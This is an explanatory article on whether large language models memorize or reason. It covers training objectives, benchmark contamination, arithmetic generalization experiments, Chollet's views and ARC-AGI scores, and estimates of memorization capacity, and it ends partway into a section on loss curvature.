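# Memorization and General Reasoning in Large Language Models

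## What do memorization, generalization and reasoning mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous collection of existing text. The finished model can reproduce a fair amount of that text from memory, and it can also solve some problems that it is unlikely to have seen. Some researchers think the models mostly retrieve and adapt what they absorbed in training, while others think they have learned procedures that count as reasoning. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, sees no consensus and guesses that the truth is a mix.

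Part of the disagreement comes from using "memorization" to mean different things. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on stopping models from copying their training data, uses it to mean exact or near-identical reproduction of training text. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) uses it to mean reasoning that generalizes poorly, which a model could show without copying any text. The claim that a model "just memorizes" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other. It helps to place each ability on a scale from recall to general skill.

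### How developers make a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers, turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the long first stage, software compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and computes a penalty:

$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

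Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w$ stands for the weights. The penalty at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which makes them convenient for studying memorization. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents.

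Three more steps follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the settings for a smaller related model, OLMo 2 1B. In that model, SFT uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining but applies it only to the answer's tokens, and the RLVR reward is ten times the checker's score.

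These objectives don't distinguish recall from computation. If the text reads "37 + 48 =" and the model gives "85" a high probability, the penalty is low whether the model memorized the sum or calculated it. Similarly, in RLVR, a checker that compares only final answers rewards a correct answer however the model found it. Finding out whether a model recalls or computes takes experiments, and the result can vary from one problem to the next.

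### Benchmarks, contamination and unfamiliar problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that people use to compare models. Contamination, which comes in degrees, is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data (the Olmo team has since fixed the error). The paper also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. That figure may be too high, because a language model judged a hundred candidates per problem, and even a small rate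 of false positives would produce a "duplicate" for most problems. The researchers checked the flagged pairs with a second model to reduce such errors.

An out-of-distribution problem differs in kind from those in the training data, so a problem can be new without being out-of-distribution. Suppose someone trains a model on a random 80% of all two-digit sums and tests it on the other 20%. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, showed that simply looking up the digit-by-digit steps from the 80% solves this test perfectly, because every step in the held-out sums also occurs in the training sums. The same lookup scored zero on a split that held out sustained carrying.

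Transfer occurs when training in one domain changes performance in another. For example, in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), small transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned to add numbers written with their digits in reverse order, but failed on numbers longer than those in training. When their training also included longer examples of a related task, such as marking where the carries fall, they could add longer numbers too.

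### From recall to general skill

One way to place an ability on the scale is to count how many different problems it serves.

Verbatim recall helps a model with only one problem in one wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses a common test for it, which gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. The test has false positives, because a model can guess the rest of some passages from its general command of language. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) distinguishes these guesses from passages that a model recalls because the training set repeats them many times.

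Recall with small changes serves the stored problem and its close variants, such as the same exercise with other names in it. A template serves a whole family of problems with the same shape. Someone who has learned the pattern for "two trains approach each other" can do hundreds of these exercises, and may get stuck when one of the trains stops at a station. Spiesberger's group saw something like this when they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves and stayed flat on a related benchmark. (The related benchmark is a weak control, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on it to begin with.)

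A general skill is a procedure that works across domains and on many kinds of problems, including kinds absent from training. It may still need memorized parts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites a line of work arguing that memorization is essential for generalization, particularly when the data contain many rare cases.

### Adding two numbers

There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, and a table of all their sums would fit in a booklet. Ten-digit numbers make about 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs, or roughly 14 million for every token in Olmo 3's pretraining. That is too many to list in a table, so a solver that reliably adds arbitrary ten-digit numbers has to compute the sums.

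The rule from school works from right to left. In column $i$, with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, incoming carry $c_i$ and base $B$:

$$s_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad \text{digit}_i = s_i \bmod B, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor s_i / B \rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

To add 37 and 48 in base 10, one adds 7 and 8 to get fifteen, writes 5 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the sum is 85. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Fifteen is one nine plus six, so one writes 6 and carries 1, and the sum is 86. Only the base $B$ has changed. A solver who understands place value can adapt to the new base, which is why some tests of unfamiliar problems use unusual bases. The same solver can add 37 seconds to 48 seconds by carrying at sixty, and get 1 minute 25 seconds.

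| Point on the scale | What the solver has | Addition problems it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim recall | The line "37 + 48 = 85" | 1 |
| Recall with small changes | The same line, plus the freedom to swap or reword it | A handful, such as "48 + 37" |
| Template | A pattern for exactly two columns | 8,100 |
| Procedure that works across domains | The column rule for any length, with the base as a setting | All 8.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> ten-digit pairs, other lengths, other bases, clock times |

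The base-10 carry rule would fall between the last two rows, because it handles numbers of any length but only one base. It has just 200 possible column steps, since each step combines two digits with a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2). All 200 occur in the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, if we write 7 as 07. A learner who has seen all of those sums has therefore seen every step needed to add numbers of any length.

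Shintani trained a tiny GPT-style model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99, and it got 92% of them right. When he wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front, such as 049 + 007 instead of 49 + 07, accuracy fell to 0.08%. It was also about zero on true three-digit sums. This is a clear example of a model relying on a template. After several rounds of targeted extra examples, though, versions of the model got between 54% and 70% of three-digit sums right, depending on the carries involved, so the failure was not a hard limit of the network.

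Even success on withheld problems can be weak evidence that a model generalizes. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained models on single-digit arithmetic and left out every expression combining 5 and 7. Their smallest model, with about 1,460 weights, solved all the withheld expressions, while larger ones solved none. But the same small model scored 0% on additions with numbers up to 19.

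Other small transformers come much closer to following the carry rule. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models started with sums of up to 10 digits and then trained on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. They stayed nearly perfect however far the carries ran when the digits were in reverse order, but in normal order their accuracy fell to 80% when a carry ran through 20 columns.

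*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a messier method in full-sized language models. In the four open models it examined, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, many neurons each responded to a rough pattern (one was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180), and their small contributions added up to the right answer. Each of these heuristics serves many problems, but none is sufficient alone. The paper found neither a table of answers nor the carry rule. The models are now old, and they had to answer in a single step without written working.

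### Right answers, general procedures and the word "reasoning"

People often confuse three separate questions about an answer: whether it is right, whether the procedure behind it is general, and whether the process counts as reasoning. A printed addition table contains right answers but no procedure for adding. A pocket calculator follows a general procedure, but few people would say it reasons. A tired accountant may well reason and still get the sum wrong.

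A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a general procedure until someone examines the error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. In most errors, the model either shifted one number by a few places or mishandled a carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two types made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

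The carry errors appeared to be independent. If a sum has $n$ borderline columns and the model makes an error on each with probability $p$, it gets the sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five is borderline in random numbers, so an error rate of 1% per borderline column would give the right answer to about 83% of 100-digit sums. The model seems to have a roughly correct procedure but execute it unreliably. The errors that shifted numbers look cruder. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, and its software also splits digits into groups of three.

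Correct answers are only weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite record of correct answers rules out every alternative of this kind, so passing one more out-of-distribution test still leaves some open.

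The argument is sound, but it also applies to people, who were Kripke's subject, so it cannot show that models in particular lack rules. It does suggest a useful test, which is to lengthen the problem step by step and measure how accuracy declines. If a model follows a rule but sometimes slips in applying it, accuracy should fall gradually. Barman and colleagues instead found that accuracy collapsed just past the training length in models trained on addition, as one would expect if the models had learned a pattern tied to that length.

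An experiment can settle whether a process is "reasoning" only after someone says what the word requires. One possible requirement is that the model holds the right intermediate results and that its answer depends on them. Dalton tested this for carries in Olmo 3. He could read the carries off the model's internal activity quite well. But when he changed that activity, the model gave the answer that a changed carry should produce in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs with one method, and in none of 64 with another. It is therefore still unclear whether the model uses the carries as the school rule does. Other researchers look for reasoning in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer.

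### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Counting the problems that an ability serves doesn't measure how much experience or built-in knowledge a system needed to acquire it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he defined intelligence as that efficiency. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes it as the ratio of the range of new situations a system can handle to the experience and built-in knowledge it started from. Once the task is fixed, developers can increase skill by adding data. Given nearly unlimited examples, even a program that copies its response from the most similar stored case could play video games at a superhuman level.

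A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, a model that learned the true carry rule after a billion worked sums would have a general procedure for addition but would have learned it inefficiently. Shintani's model does badly on both measures.

Chollet, who has been a prominent sceptic about language models, said in 2024 that they "work via memorization and interpolation" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The textbook goes further and argues that a transformer fails to encode the exact addition algorithm because it is a chain of smooth transformations, which is poorly suited to discrete steps. The near-perfect results on reversed addition are hard to reconcile with the strong form of that claim. The textbook also acknowledges that OpenAI's o3 model, previewed in December 2024, showed signs of real fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

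Chollet's definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, the kind in his own ARC-AGI benchmark. That worry is fair for the benchmark but weaker for the distinction, which does not depend on those puzzles. For example, one could instead count how many worked examples a solver needs before it can add in base 9.

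## How could a model that mostly memorizes also have a general skill?

A language model's abilities can range from recall to general skill, so a model that mostly memorizes may still have some general skill. One reason to expect this mixture is that a model has far less storage space than its training text takes up.

### The argument from limited space

The argument has six steps:

1. A model has a fixed number of weights, which is too few to store all of its training text.
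2. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction penalty, so a stored pattern that improves many predictions is worth more than one that improves a single prediction.
3. A procedure for solving many problems usually takes less space than a list of their answers.
4. Training therefore produces some reusable procedures, and some of these also work on problems that were absent from the training text.
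5. Much of the text follows no rule, so a model can predict it only by storing it.
6. A trained model will therefore contain a lot of memorized material and some general skill.

No one person seems to have originated this argument, but most of it was stated early and clearly in a June 2024 conversation, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that one program for many skills is more efficient to store than a program for each, so larger models should learn increasingly general ones. Chollet agreed that models have to compress what they learn and that they build new programs out of pieces of old ones. He concluded that they "have some degree of generalization". He also pointed to the older minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest program that fits the data will generalize best.

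Olmo 3's pretraining text is far too large for a model with 32 billion weights to store in full. Its 5.9 trillion tokens come to roughly 24 terabytes, at about four characters per token. The weights take up 64 gigabytes, at two bytes each, which is less than a three-hundredth of that. Ordinary file compression would be nowhere near enough to make up the difference. But the same model has plenty of room for every answer to a benchmark of a few thousand questions, so lack of space can't show that it computes those answers.

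Whether training finds the compact procedure is less certain. Training changes the weights in small steps and can settle on something messier, like the overlapping heuristics for arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues found. Patel's example of training that does find a compact procedure was grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to solve new ones. Chollet described this as memorization plus a pressure towards simpler solutions, and accepted that the result is generalization. Grokking shows that training can replace memorized answers with a rule, but not how often this happens in a large model, which has many tasks to learn and sees most of its text only a few times.

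The weakest step is the claim that the procedures also work on problems absent from training. A model keeps a procedure because it helps with the training text, and the penalty is the same whether or not the procedure would work elsewhere. Shintani's small model could add two-digit numbers, and a rule that also covered three digits would not have helped it. Chollet said larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more reusable pieces, but only when the new patterns resemble the old. Patel asked why there should be a fixed limit on how general the pieces can become. The space argument doesn't settle that question, and it doesn't imply that a skill learned in one field will help in another.

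Language models almost certainly need to store some text exactly. *Reason to Rote* mentions that they reproduce text such as phone numbers and random sequences of tokens, and a model could not work out someone's phone number by reasoning. So the argument makes a mixture of memorization and general skill likely, but it doesn't establish how much of each a model has.

### Two mistaken inferences

A model that memorizes can also reason. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* gives an example with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are the same kind." Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. If Bob instead says "We are different kinds", the answer reverses, so a model that repeats the memorized answer gets it wrong.

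After fine-tuning on such puzzles, models solved nearly all of the training puzzles but failed when the researchers changed them slightly, which suggests that they had memorized the answers. Yet the models that had memorized more also solved more new puzzles, and they coped relatively well with changes to those. The same training had produced both memorization and skill. (The skill was in knights-and-knaves puzzles, so this is not evidence of transfer to other fields.)

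Recall can even build on a general skill. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained models on four-digit sums and on questions that require chaining two facts, with wrong answers planted in a small part of the data. The models could learn those wrong answers only by memorizing them. Yet when they retrieved one, they still computed the intermediate results of the correct solution, which the answer didn't reveal.

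Calling a model "just" a pattern matcher or "just" a lookup table doesn't settle whether it has a general skill. Models do match patterns, and like a table they turn inputs into outputs, but a pattern can cover one sentence or all of addition. "Just predicting the next word" describes what developers train a model to do, not how the model does it. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans who can do algebra, so a simple objective can lead to complex abilities. That doesn't show whether next-word prediction has done so in a particular model.

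Solving a new problem doesn't show that a model mostly reasons, because the problem may need only a stored special case. In 2024, Chollet gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A model could therefore decode an entirely new message with a shift of three without knowing the general method. Newer models may well handle a shift of nine, but the example still shows why solving a new problem may not require a general method.

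Even success on an unfamiliar kind of problem shows only that a model has some general skill. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, asks the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In January 2025 Chollet wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that a system that passes it "exhibits non-zero fluid intelligence", but that passing reveals little about how much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) supports his caution. A preview of o3 scored 87.5%, but it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $4,560 per puzzle, when a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

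### Three meanings of "mostly"

"Mostly" can refer to the share of the network's space that memorized material takes up, the share of correct answers that come from recall, or the share of recent improvement that comes from recall. These shares can differ widely even in a very small example.

Suppose a model has to reproduce exactly a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, including 100 misprinted answers. Storing every answer separately takes about 7.5 bits per sum, or 60,600 bits in total, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. The carry rule can be stored as 200 column steps at about 4.3 bits each, or roughly 860 bits, if we ignore the instructions for moving between columns. Each misprint adds about 20 bits, 13 to identify the sum and 7.5 for its wrong answer, or about 2,050 bits for all 100. The rule and the list of misprints together therefore take about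 2,900 bits, a twentieth of the full table.

This model uses about 70% of its capacity for memorized exceptions, but the rule produces 8,000 of its 8,100 answers. Whether it mostly memorizes therefore depends on whether we measure capacity or answers. If the previous version had the rule but only half of the exceptions, all of the improvement since then comes from memorization, even though nearly all of the answers come from the rule.

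Real disputes mix up these meanings too. When Patel pointed out that GPT-4 could solve school mathematics that GPT-2 could not, Chollet replied that GPT-4 had more skill and a wider range of skills but "the same degree of generalization". His claim was about the source of the gains, so measuring how much of GPT-4's network holds facts would not test it. The share of answers that a model recalls also depends on the test. A model could recall nearly every answer in a quiz about capital cities and none in a set of sums in base 9.

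### A toy model of test scores

A simple formula shows how recall can hide changes in general skill. The numbers here are illustrations and do not describe any real model. Let $r$ be the share of problems that a model solves by recall, and let $s$ be the success rate of its general skill on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A = r + (1-r)s$$

Suppose that general skill improves and $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

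| Share solved by recall, $r$ | Accuracy at $s = 0.1$ | Accuracy at $s = 0.3$ | Gain | Share of correct answers from recall at $s = 0.3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 27% |

Skill triples in both rows, but accuracy rises by 2 percentage points in one and 18 in the other. The gain is $(1-r)$ times the increase in $s$, so accuracy barely improves on a test that the model largely remembers. In the top row, the model gets most of its answers from memory, but all of its recent gain in accuracy comes from skill.

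The error rate, $(1-r)(1-s)$, is more informative. It falls by 22% in both rows, from 0.09 to 0.07 in the top row and from 0.81 to 0.63 in the bottom row. So if $r$ stays the same, the percentage drop in errors reflects the change in skill, however much the model remembers.

But $r$ may not stay the same, and $r$ and $s$ are interchangeable in the formula. A model with $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$ scores 0.37, and so does a model with $r = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$. A tester can't tell these models apart by their scores, and a rise from 0.19 to 0.37 could come from either more skill or more recall. To separate skill from recall, the tester has to change the problems. If the new problems are equally hard but impossible to recall, $r$ falls to zero and accuracy equals $s$. The model in the top row would drop from 0.93 to 0.30. The remaining 0.30 is its general skill, so the drop doesn't prove that it had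 only memorized.

The formula assumes that recall always gives the right answer. But a model may recognize a famous riddle, miss a changed detail and give the usual answer. If misleading memories cause wrong answers on a share $m$ of the problems, accuracy becomes $r + (1-r-m)s$. With $r = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$, the same improvement in skill raises accuracy only from 0.16 to 0.28, because the model doesn't use its skill on those problems.

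Another assumption is that a single success rate, $s$, describes all the problems the model hasn't memorized. If developers add data that lets the model recall the easier ones, the remaining problems are harder on average, so $s$ falls even though the model is no worse at solving any given problem.

### What if recall and skill cannot be separated?

The toy model also assumes that recall and skill can change independently. That is doubtful, because general skill often needs remembered facts. Suppose that solving a new problem takes three facts, that the model knows each one with probability $k$, and that it combines them correctly with probability $q$. Then

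$$s = q k^3$$

With $q = 0.9$, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts $s$ from 0.11 to 0.31. This is almost the same rise as in the table, but here the model knows more facts and is no better at combining them. Someone using the first formula would mistake this for an improvement in general skill.

There is some evidence of this overlap. Du and colleagues found that recall relied on mechanisms for reasoning. A study quoted in Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, suggests that arithmetic also uses parts of a network that serve memorized sequences. *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, the project page for the knights-and-knaves study, reports attempts to predict whether a model had solved each puzzle by memory or by reasoning. Predictors were scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. For a version of GPT-4o mini, the best predictor based on puzzle features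 scored 0.63 when the model had trained on answers alone and 0.79 when it had trained on worked steps. So the two kinds of puzzle differ, but a tester could not confidently sort each one into the right group.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models* reports that, in four models, a straight boundary in the network's internal activity separated questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for memory. Strengthening the activity on the reasoning side made the models better at applying rules. This is good evidence that models handle the two types of question differently. But the boundary separates whole questions, and a model could still answer a reasoning question with a template or use remembered facts along the way.

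If memory and skill can't be separated, a tester can still calculate $r$ and $s$ for a particular test, but the two are no longer independent settings inside the model, so it would make little sense to ask how accuracy would change if skill rose and memory stayed fixed. A tester can still measure how well the model does when a particular thing it could have remembered is removed. The argument against the two mistaken inferences also still holds, because it requires only that a model use both memory and skill, and the planted wrong answers show it using both in a single response.

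### Chollet's view and how it has changed

When Chollet says that language models mainly memorize, he uses the word broadly. He told Patel that a person who learns to add is "memorizing an algorithm", so he allows that models may have learned some fairly general procedures.

Chollet mainly distinguished between fetching a program and making a new one. A model that fetches applies a template it already has, which he was willing to call reasoning in one sense. In the more demanding sense, reasoning means assembling a new program on the spot for a problem that no stored program fits. (The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati expresses a similar doubt about models with the phrase "approximate retrieval.") Chollet also thought the difference was a matter of degree. He placed language models and program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that fits the examples, at "just different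 ends of the spectrum." He described language models as combining a huge memory with a shallow search, and program synthesis as combining a few basic operations with a deep search.

Chollet's view is hard to test without a way to identify in advance the template a model would need, because almost any success could be explained as fetching one from memory. Patel mentioned that Gemini 1.5 had translated a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet assumed that the model had found the required template in its vast training data. He said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were truly new to it. His puzzles were an attempt to create such cases.

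In a post reproduced in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet wrote that models could not adapt to novelty, "at least until you start doing active inference" or use them inside a search. Active inference here means adjusting to the problem while working on it. He told Patel that a language-model approach by the researcher Jack Cole scored only 1–2% on Chollet's puzzles with its weights frozen, but became competitive when it first fine-tuned itself on each puzzle's examples. Patel put that score at 35%.

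Chollet changed his view of what these systems could do after the o3 result in December 2024. Writing for ARC Prize, he still described older models as storing small programs that they "memorize, fetch, apply", but he said that o3 could recombine its knowledge into new programs. He guessed that it did this by searching through possible chains of thought. He called the result a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

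Chollet still had doubts about making models larger. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reports that in another 2025 talk he credited the gains on unfamiliar tasks to systems that adapt while solving a problem. So his revised view is that a pretrained model supplies the knowledge, but fluid intelligence needs something more.

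In 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. He again criticized current models, telling Fast Company that they struggled because "they are reliant on memorization and retrieval". According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, top models then scored below 1%, and Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that carried its earlier reasoning forward.

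By Chollet's standard, that is real progress. It is also strong evidence that current systems can do more than retrieve, though the scores don't show how much practice on similar games contributed. Gary Marcus, another long-standing sceptic, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, and that the key unknown was how robust this ability is.

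### Crystallized and fluid intelligence as a continuum

Some writers on AI defended a related view in 2026, that language models have mostly crystallized intelligence, psychology's term for accumulated knowledge and skill, and a smaller amount of fluid intelligence. They saw no sharp line between the two, but a range from rules of thumb that work only in narrow circumstances to a system that could enter an unknown environment, work out how it behaves and invent whatever tools it needed.

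The number of tasks a pattern helps with is a guide to its place on the continuum from memorization to general skill, and so is the amount of earlier text a simple program would need to imitate it. A program that sees only the last three words could complete "once upon a" with "time", but it couldn't track who has the stolen necklace in a detective story.

Models' improvement at chess is evidence that they have some fluid intelligence. The number of chess games in their general training text has probably changed little since 2023, so better play may reflect broader skills. Models also do better on many problems when they write more before answering, which would be surprising if they only looked up answers. But one version of Claude playing a Pokémon game wrote itself bad notes and got stuck, while an adaptable player would have noticed the problem and changed the notes. All of this evidence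 is only suggestive, and the chess argument in particular rests on a guess about training data.

Some critics accept the continuum but think this evidence overstates how fluid the models are. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on an ARC puzzle, its reasoning referred to green and magenta, although its input contained only numbers. It was evidently familiar with the format, even if it had never seen that puzzle. Models have also used tens of thousands of tokens on puzzles that most people solve almost immediately, which looks partly like brute force. But a model that solves a puzzle slowly has still solved it, and heavy use of tokens suggests that the model is inefficient without showing that it remembered the answer.

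Another objection is that a model with frozen weights has to work out a problem again each time it comes up, unless someone saves the solution and supplies it later. A person can usually remember the solution, so the next occasion requires only crystallized skill. The same weakness in fluid intelligence may therefore limit a model more than it would limit a person.

Training on many different environments might also teach a model habits that make it adaptable, such as trying one change at a time, keeping track of the results and dropping a plan that isn't working. These habits would be crystallized, since the model learned them from practice, yet they would help in new situations. This suggests that fluid and crystallized intelligence aren't separate, and that a model could become more fluid by learning the right crystallized skills. How much it can gain this way matters for forecasts that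 progress will depend on collecting data for each domain.

### A small "cognitive core"

If general skill takes up little space, developers might be able to keep it and leave out most of the facts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed such a model. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In the toy model, it would have a low $r$ and a high $s$. It would look up most of the facts it needed.

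Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, explains that a small enough model would be attractive because it could run constantly on a phone at almost no cost, for example to research topics or summarize messages. If a message concerned an unfamiliar subject, the model could use a short summary from a search, which would cost far less than running a model large enough to store that information.

The main objection, which Goedecke also gives, is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. In the formula $s = qk^3$, removing facts lowers $k$ and therefore $s$, even if the ability to combine facts is intact. A search can supply missing facts, but only if the model has enough background knowledge to search for them. Similarly, a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think to look up its symptoms.

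Chollet told Patel that memory and intelligence are separate components, which lends some support to the idea of a cognitive core. But he also said that intelligence without an extensive memory would have too little material to work with. The two statements are consistent, because intelligence can be separate from memory and still need it.

The proposed core would still need language, common concepts and general methods, but it could leave out minor historical dates and the plots of obscure films. Some knowledge is harder to classify. A worked proof in a textbook is a particular piece of text, but a model may also learn a method from it that it can use elsewhere. Developers who removed such texts to save space might also remove part of the skill.

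## Do memorization and reasoning use separate parts of the network?

Memorization and reasoning use partly separate parts of the network. Researchers can remove some of a language model's weights so that it can no longer recite most of the text it memorized but still solves logic puzzles about as well as before. But when small models recall a memorized answer, they also use the steps that work out the correct one.

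### How much a model can store

Memorization of ordinary text is hard to measure because a model can predict much of a sentence from its general command of language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. No pattern could help a model predict the strings, so any improvement over guessing had to come from memorization.

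The models, which had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (individual weights), memorized small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store anything.

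For real text, the researchers compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The number of bits a model has memorized about a passage $x$ is roughly

$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of $2^{-60}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-20}$, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of the passage. If both models can work out the value of $2^{100}$ equally well, the answer counts as zero bits of memorization, even if it appeared in the training data.

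Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits} = 3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

$$\frac{2.88 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits}}{1.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token}$$

Storing unfamiliar text word for word takes roughly 4 bits per token, even for a model already trained on the language. This model could therefore store about 7 billion tokens exactly, or one in every 2,000 that it saw, if it stored nothing else. That rules out storing the whole training text. Even if every 16-bit weight held its maximum of 16 bits, the model would have only 0.009 bits per training token.

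The limit still leaves room for a lot of useful or frequently repeated text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. At the rate above, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes about 400,000 bits, and a model with 70 billion parameters would have room for more than 600,000 such novels.

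Other estimates of capacity are mostly lower than 3.6 bits per parameter, partly because the amount a model stores depends heavily on how often it sees each fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored about 0.8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits and cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model probably stores much less from a page it sees only once.

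Morris and colleagues also found that their models memorized individual passages of web text until they ran out of capacity, and started to improve on new text only with larger training sets. The researchers suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, as the argument from limited space predicts. With very large training sets, the models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, which illustrates how completion tests can give false positives for memorization.

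### What curvature measures

These estimates don't show where in the network a model stores memorized material. In late 2025, a team at Goodfire tried to locate this material by examining how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). Their method used a property of the loss, the prediction penalty that training reduces.

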